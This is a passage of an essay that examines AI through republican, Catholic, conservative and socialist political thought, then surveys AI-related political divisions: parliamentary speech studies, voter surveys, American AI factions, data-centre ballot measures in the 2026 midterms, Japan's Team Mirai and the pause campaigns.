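In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies republican ideas to the algorithms behind advertising and social media. He argues that companies can shape what users do and believe, and even influence elections, while users have almost no way to hold them accountable. One of his examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that ads don't spoil the surprise. National regulators struggle because the companies operate across borders and change their products quickly.

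Hamilton stretches the concept too far here, because the man can avoid the problem with two clicks, whereas a slave cannot avoid his master. Republicans have a better case when people cannot leave, as when an algorithm decides whether somebody gets a loan or is put on a watch list. They would also have a strong case if most people came to rely on AI agents to handle their money and their dealings with the state, and the companies could change the agents' behaviour overnight. Republicans would object even if the companies never abused this power, because the companies would still have it.

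Some republicans think algorithms could reduce domination. In work that Hamilton discusses, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials less room to act on moods or favouritism. A benefits claimant might reasonably prefer fixed rules to a clerk who dislikes her. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must be able to challenge the decisions, since otherwise the algorithm carries out the wishes of whoever made it. Hamilton accepts this. He is less satisfied with the British lawyer Jamie Susskind's proposal that algorithms meet the moral standards of the community, because a democratic majority can dominate people too.

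Republicans have a clearer objection to a benevolent AI ruler than Goldstein and Salib, who defend democracy for its results. A republican would object even if the ruler never made a mistake, because its subjects could not remove it.

*Gradual disempowerment* is harder for republicans to answer. By Pettit's definition, people are unfree only if someone dominates them, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario nobody seizes power. If algorithms have no will, as Sparks and Jayaram say, people who control nothing are still free by this definition, because nobody dominates them. To avoid this conclusion, republicans would have to say that a system can dominate people without any person or group in charge. Some Marxists already say this about markets, but it would change the core concept of republicanism.

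### Where the four agree

| Tradition | Core concept | Conclusion about AI | Main strain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholic social teaching | The dignity of every human being | Machines must stay instruments, with people responsible | Work as the normal way to earn a living |
| Conservatism | Gradual change within an inherited way of life | Slow AI down or refuse some of it | Free markets are driving the change |
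| Socialism | Equality, and activity as labour | Share the ownership of the machines | Workers lose the power to strike |
| Republicanism | Freedom from unaccountable power | Make AI companies answer to the people they affect | Power that nobody in particular holds |

People in all four traditions distrust a future in which a few companies own the machines and everyone else depends on their goodwill. Many also want ownership to be widespread. The Scottish Conservative Noel Skelton coined the phrase "property-owning democracy" in 1923. The economist James Meade, who had advised a Labour government, used it in a 1964 book in which he worried about automation, and Rawls took it from Meade. Leo XIII wanted workers to own land, and republicans since the seventeenth century have thought that citizens need property to be independent. A law that gave everyone a stake in AI could therefore win support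 from people who agree on little else. Dawn reports that an American teachers' union and the progressive group Public Citizen have already signed the same declaration on AI as Steve Bannon.

The four traditions agree much more about what to prevent than about what to aim for. They would disagree about a world in which AI is safe, everyone owns an equal share of it, citizens can overrule it and nobody needs to work. Marx would have welcomed the free time. A republican could be satisfied too, and Pettit has defended a basic income because people with their own income don't have to please an employer. Conti would still see a loss, since he thinks people exist to produce and achieve as well as to consume. Many Catholics would worry about what people were becoming without work, even if they welcomed the equality.

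Republicans can therefore explain why people deserve an income without working, while the other three have to revise what they believe about work. None of the four has a ready answer about what people would owe an artificial person. Socialists would have to decide whether a machine that did all the labour was a tool or an exploited worker. Conservatives would have no inherited relationship with such a being to preserve. Catholics already count angels as persons, so they accept that a person need not be human, but they also believe that God creates every human soul directly, and that teaching doesn't explain how engineers could make a person. Republicans would face the hardest choice. A company that can rewrite an artificial person's values and switch it off is its master by Pettit's definition, but if the company gave up that power, a being much more capable than people might become their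 master.

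## The political movements and divisions AI has produced

Whether AI produces new doctrines depends on voters and parties as well as arguments, and by late 2026 both groups had begun to react to AI. In November, Americans opposed data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, in 40 of 41 local votes. American voters seldom agree this much, so AI might be creating a new political division, though it might also be feeding existing ones.

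### Lipset and Rokkan on cleavages

In 1967 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset and the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan traced the parties of Western Europe to four old conflicts. As rulers built nation states, they clashed with outlying regions and with the Church. Industrialisation then set farmers against manufacturers, mainly over tariffs, and workers against employers. This last conflict produced a socialist or labour party in nearly every country.

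A conflict of this kind is a *cleavage* if it shapes parties and votes for generations. Lipset and Rokkan noticed that the party systems of the 1960s still mostly reflected the conflicts of the 1920s. In their account, the parties that recruited the mass of new voters as the suffrage widened left little room for later parties. But Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in 2018 that immigration and European integration had created another cleavage, with green parties at one end and the radical right at the other.

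Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair gave a stricter definition in 1990, in which a cleavage needs a social group with common interests, a sense among its members that they belong together, and organisations that last. Factory workers in 1900 had all three. The best evidence that AI has produced a new cleavage would be people who used to vote differently starting to vote alike because of how AI affects them. If left-wing parties take one side and right-wing parties the other, an old cleavage has absorbed the issue.

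### AI and work in 33 parliaments

The largest study so far suggests that existing political traditions can absorb AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to code what each speaker feared, hoped for and proposed. The model was not given the speaker's party family. They compared its codings with 728 done by people, and the two mostly matched.

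The share of speeches about AI and work roughly tripled over the period, but only from about 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. The parties raised the subject about equally often but described it very differently.

| Party family | Effect of AI on work | Most common proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radical left | A threat, in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulate or restrict AI |
| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between restricting and promoting AI |
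| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Promote and invest in AI |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats | An opportunity, in at least 80 per cent of speeches | Promote and invest in AI |
| Radical right | An opportunity, in at least 80 per cent of speeches | Promote and invest in AI |

Promotion and investment made up 55.2 per cent of the proposals, regulation and restriction 21.8 per cent and training 20.6 per cent. Only 2.3 per cent were about compensating the losers, through measures such as income support or a shorter working week, although many political scientists had expected parties to argue about how to do this. Even the speeches in favour of regulation were more often about copyright and the creative industries than about algorithms that supervise workers. Parties in government were keener on AI than parties in opposition.

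This looks like the familiar division between left and right, with the radical left most eager to restrain business. However, Chueri and Törnberg sorted speakers into seven existing party families, so their design could not easily have revealed a new family. They also note that visible job losses could change the pattern quickly.

### What voters believe

Voters had begun to divide over AI's economic effects as early as November 2023. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians what AI would do to prices, wages and jobs. Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, they found four groups. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, calls them Complementers, who expect AI to help workers; Substituters, who expect it to replace them;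 Skeptics, who doubt it will have the promised effects; and Uncertains.

Substituters are more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation, and limits on immigration. The beliefs already matched party lines. Dolan (2026), reporting on the published version in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, concludes that existing debates will absorb AI. That is a lot to conclude from one survey carried out only a year after ChatGPT's release.

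More recent polls show less partisanship, at least about whether the government should act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not strongly polarised politics. They found that people knew little about AI and were pessimistic about its effect on jobs.

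These results are compatible, because people can agree that the government should do more and still disagree about what. A Substituter who wants to tax automation and a Complementer who wants better training might both tell a pollster that the government has done too little.

*The Politics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that Democrats more often work in occupations exposed to AI, and that this explains most of the difference in how the two parties' supporters use it. Occupational exposure does not explain the fear of losing one's job to AI. Democrats and Republicans were equally afraid until the end of 2025, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened.

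Expectations of AI also differ by income. In a poll reported by Semafor, four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 per cent of those earning under $50,000. If that gap came to decide votes, it would look much like the old division between labour and capital.

### Robots and the radical right

Earlier automation suggests that people who lose from a technology may not vote about it at all. In 2021 Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig published a study of 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, when factories were installing industrial robots. They used employment patterns from before the robots arrived to estimate how likely each person was to work in each occupation, because a machinist who lost his job to a robot and now delivers parcels would appear safe from robots if judged by his current job. They then combined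 these probabilities with how easily machines could do the work of each occupation and how fast the country was adopting robots.

People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and the effects of globalisation. Yet radical-right parties campaigned mostly on immigration and national decline and said little about robots. Fear of AI could likewise deepen the political divide over immigration without creating a separate divide over AI. The radical right in the parliaments Chueri and Törnberg studied welcomes AI, while the people Borwein and Magistro call Substituters want less immigration.

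But AI may threaten different people. Robots mostly replaced factory workers, whereas Brookings (2026) found that 62 of the 100 American counties whose jobs are most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. A laid-off analyst in a Democratic city may be much less likely than a laid-off machinist to turn to the radical right.

### Six American factions

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the most detailed account of American AI politics and describes six groups. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, the progressive non-profit that produced it.

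| Faction | What its members believe | Role in the 2026 elections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance, and regulation protects big firms and helps China | Spent $27.9 million |
| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its makers need binding rules now | Spent most of a further $44.4 million |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI, not the technology | Spent the rest of the $44.4 million |
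| AI Ethics | AI's bias and discrimination are the main danger | Spent nothing |
| MAGA Populists | AI and Big Tech threaten children, workers and communities | Turned against data centres as voters |
| Pragmatists | No doctrine of their own | Worked on the wording of bills |

The factions often use the same words for different things. According to an earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions*, "safety" means preventing human extinction to the AI Safety faction and preventing discrimination to AI Ethics. To MAGA Populists, the nationalist part of Donald Trump's base, it means protecting children. Many in the Tech Right see it as an excuse for rules that favour established companies. Freeden expects such struggles over meaning within and between ideologies, and this one remains unresolved.

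Most of the factions clearly fit an existing political tradition. The Tech Right's case for free markets is classical liberalism, the AI Populists belong to the progressive left, and the MAGA Populists are conservatives. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that the MAGA Populists want limits on chatbots for children and on data centres, but that some of their proposals are vague, especially about labour. AI Safety doesn't clearly fit any tradition, and its leaders deliberately court both parties.

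The factions also form alliances across party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of the ban included Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Rand Paul, a libertarian. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that progressives in the House hope to work with libertarians again on surveillance. Noema's *A New Political Compass* argues that a deeper conflict, between technologists and environmentalists, divides both left and right.

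### The November 2026 midterms

Data centres drew the clearest response. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that of the 41 local measures, voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. Teale (2026), in *Voters reject data centers in local ballot initiatives*, also counted one industry win, although Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted two the day after the vote.

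The score overstates national opposition, because such measures reach the ballot mainly where people are already fighting over a project. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 in Ohio, more than half the total. But opposition was broad nationally too. Gage cites a national poll from the summer in which 61 per cent opposed a data centre near their home and 14 per cent supported one.

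It is harder to tell whether AI decided many votes for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But in NBC's poll before the election, only 3 per cent named AI data centres as the most important issue, and a Republican pollster whom Mills quotes put AI last, at 1 per cent. The difference probably comes from the questions, since a voter can call several issues "major" but name only one as the most important. Reason adds that many people oppose data centres because they expect higher electricity bills, so some of them may have told pollsters that their main concern was the cost of living.

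Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, had spent $72.3 million on AI as of 6 November, according to Gage, who used a tracker of federal filings. Later filings may raise that figure. The Tech Right's main network, Leading the Future, lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. The two AI Populist groups opposed ten candidates, and all ten lost. One group opposed six and the other five, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed.

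Nine of those ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took control of Congress and gained more than 40 House seats. If a wave moved every district six points towards the Democrats, nine Republicans with leads of under five points would all lose, even if the group targeting them spent nothing. Super PACs deliberately choose close races, so their targets are unusually likely to lose in a bad year for their party.

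Races that the wave cannot explain are more informative. The Anthropic-funded network backed candidates in both parties who favoured AI safety rules. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests party mattered much more than the money. In a Democratic primary in New York, groups that favour safety rules spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, and a Tech Right group spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost by 39 per cent to 35. The best evidence for the AI Populists is the tenth candidate, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is weak evidence.

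Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had pro-AI records, but that means little without the same figure for the Republicans who kept their seats. It also found that, on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), the two parties in Congress were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. Republican voters were much less keen on data centres than Republicans in Congress were.

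### Team Mirai and the pause campaigns

Japan's Team Mirai ("Team Future") is the most successful party so far to come out of the AI boom. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, founded it in May 2025. It won one seat in the upper house that July and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house in February 2026. Its members use AI to collect and sort public comments on their policies and want to modernise the state with software.

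Unlike many single-issue parties, Team Mirai also has a position on tax. It opposed cutting Japan's consumption tax, which most of its rivals promised to do, and wanted to lower workers' social insurance contributions first. This is a sensible programme for a moderate party of young professionals, but a liberal could support all of it without any theory of AI. The German Pirates also let members shape policy online, and their success did not last.

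Other AI parties have been closer to art or publicity. A Danish artists' group created the Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot as its leader and a programme based on the writings of fringe parties. It never collected enough signatures to stand for parliament. In Britain's 2024 election, a businessman stood in Brighton as "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. He had promised to gather voters' opinions through an AI system and vote as they wished.

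The campaigns to pause AI are more serious. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. More than 30,000 people signed its open letter, but the leading labs carried on. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands that spring, organises protests in several countries and wants a treaty to halt the most powerful systems until their makers can show they are safe. Gage sums up the American version as "shut it all down" and places it inside the AI Safety faction, where its supporters argue with people who would rather work with the labs.

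### Coalitions and doctrines

Sanders and Paul could both vote to protect state AI laws, but they would soon disagree about what to do with AI companies' profits. Their alliance covers one issue, while a political doctrine would also have to include positions on who should get what, who should decide and who counts as a member of society.

| Movement | Who gets what | Who decides | Who belongs | Step on the scale |
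| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre opposition | Lower bills for residents | Local voters | No position | New policy inside existing traditions |
| AI Populists | Some want to tax AI companies | Elected governments | No position | New policy inside existing traditions |
| Team Mirai | Lower social insurance contributions | Parliament, with AI tools | No new position | New policy inside existing traditions |
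| AI Safety and pause campaigns | No shared position | Governments, perhaps through a treaty | Mostly humans | Thin ideology at most |

The AI safety movement comes closest to a new ideology because it makes human survival central, which no older tradition does. But its supporters have to take their views on tax and welfare from other ideologies. Campaigns to pause AI development also face the problem that world federalists faced, since voters in one country cannot impose a halt on the others.

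The AI Populists have the beginnings of a programme on distribution. Some of them want a "token tax" on the text that AI models process, partly to get the labs to negotiate. But the coalition is fragile. Gage reports that some AI Populists think data centres are the wrong issue to fight over, and that building unions want the construction jobs while teachers' unions help fund the campaign against AI companies' candidates. Voters may not share the AI Populists' dislike of the companies. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, cites a November 2025 poll in which seven large technology companies had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" as a category scored −2.

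### The comparison with the 1830s

People who expect something new can argue it is far too early to judge. When the Chartists began to organise in 1838, workers mostly wanted the vote, and mass socialist parties were still decades away. The politics of AI may be at a similar stage. In the discussion that Mills reports, Nick Penniman, who runs the American reform group Issue One, compared the backlash to the industrial revolution and said AI was only beginning to drive elections.

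A new party could also appeal to voters whose views on AI differ from those of politicians. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected AI to help workers and preferred long-term policies, whereas the public more often expected it to replace workers and wanted protection soon. Chueri and Törnberg suspect a similar difference between national parliaments and the public, but cannot prove it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, admitted in the same discussion as Penniman that he did not think anyone yet had a robust answer to workers' fears.

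The case that existing traditions can absorb AI starts with how quickly existing politicians have responded to it. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Texas Democrats made data centres a prominent part of their platforms. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wanted to end a tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor who lost, had also become more sceptical of them. AI may also be reviving an old political division. Meyerson (2026), in *A Tectonic (or Techtonic) Shift in American Politics?*, sees anger at technology billionaires as a return to the populism of the 1890s, when farmers and workers blamed the robber barons.

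Lipset and Rokkan's theory gives another reason to expect absorption. In the 1830s most workers had no vote and no mass party to represent them, so socialists could later recruit them without winning them away from another party. Almost every adult in a rich democracy today can already vote, and most have voted for an existing party. American election rules also disadvantage new parties. New AI parties are more likely to win seats in countries with proportional representation. Most green parties first succeeded in such countries, and Team Mirai won most of its seats through proportional representation.

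AI has not yet created a group like the factory workers either. Programmers, translators and call-centre staff may fear for their jobs, but they work in different places, earn very different wages and have little history of organising together. Absorption therefore looks more likely for now, though most of this evidence predates any large loss of jobs. Magistro plans to survey 2,000 Americans in each of four waves over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. If Substituters from both parties began to want the same policies and vote for the same candidates, that would be the first good sign of a new cleavage.
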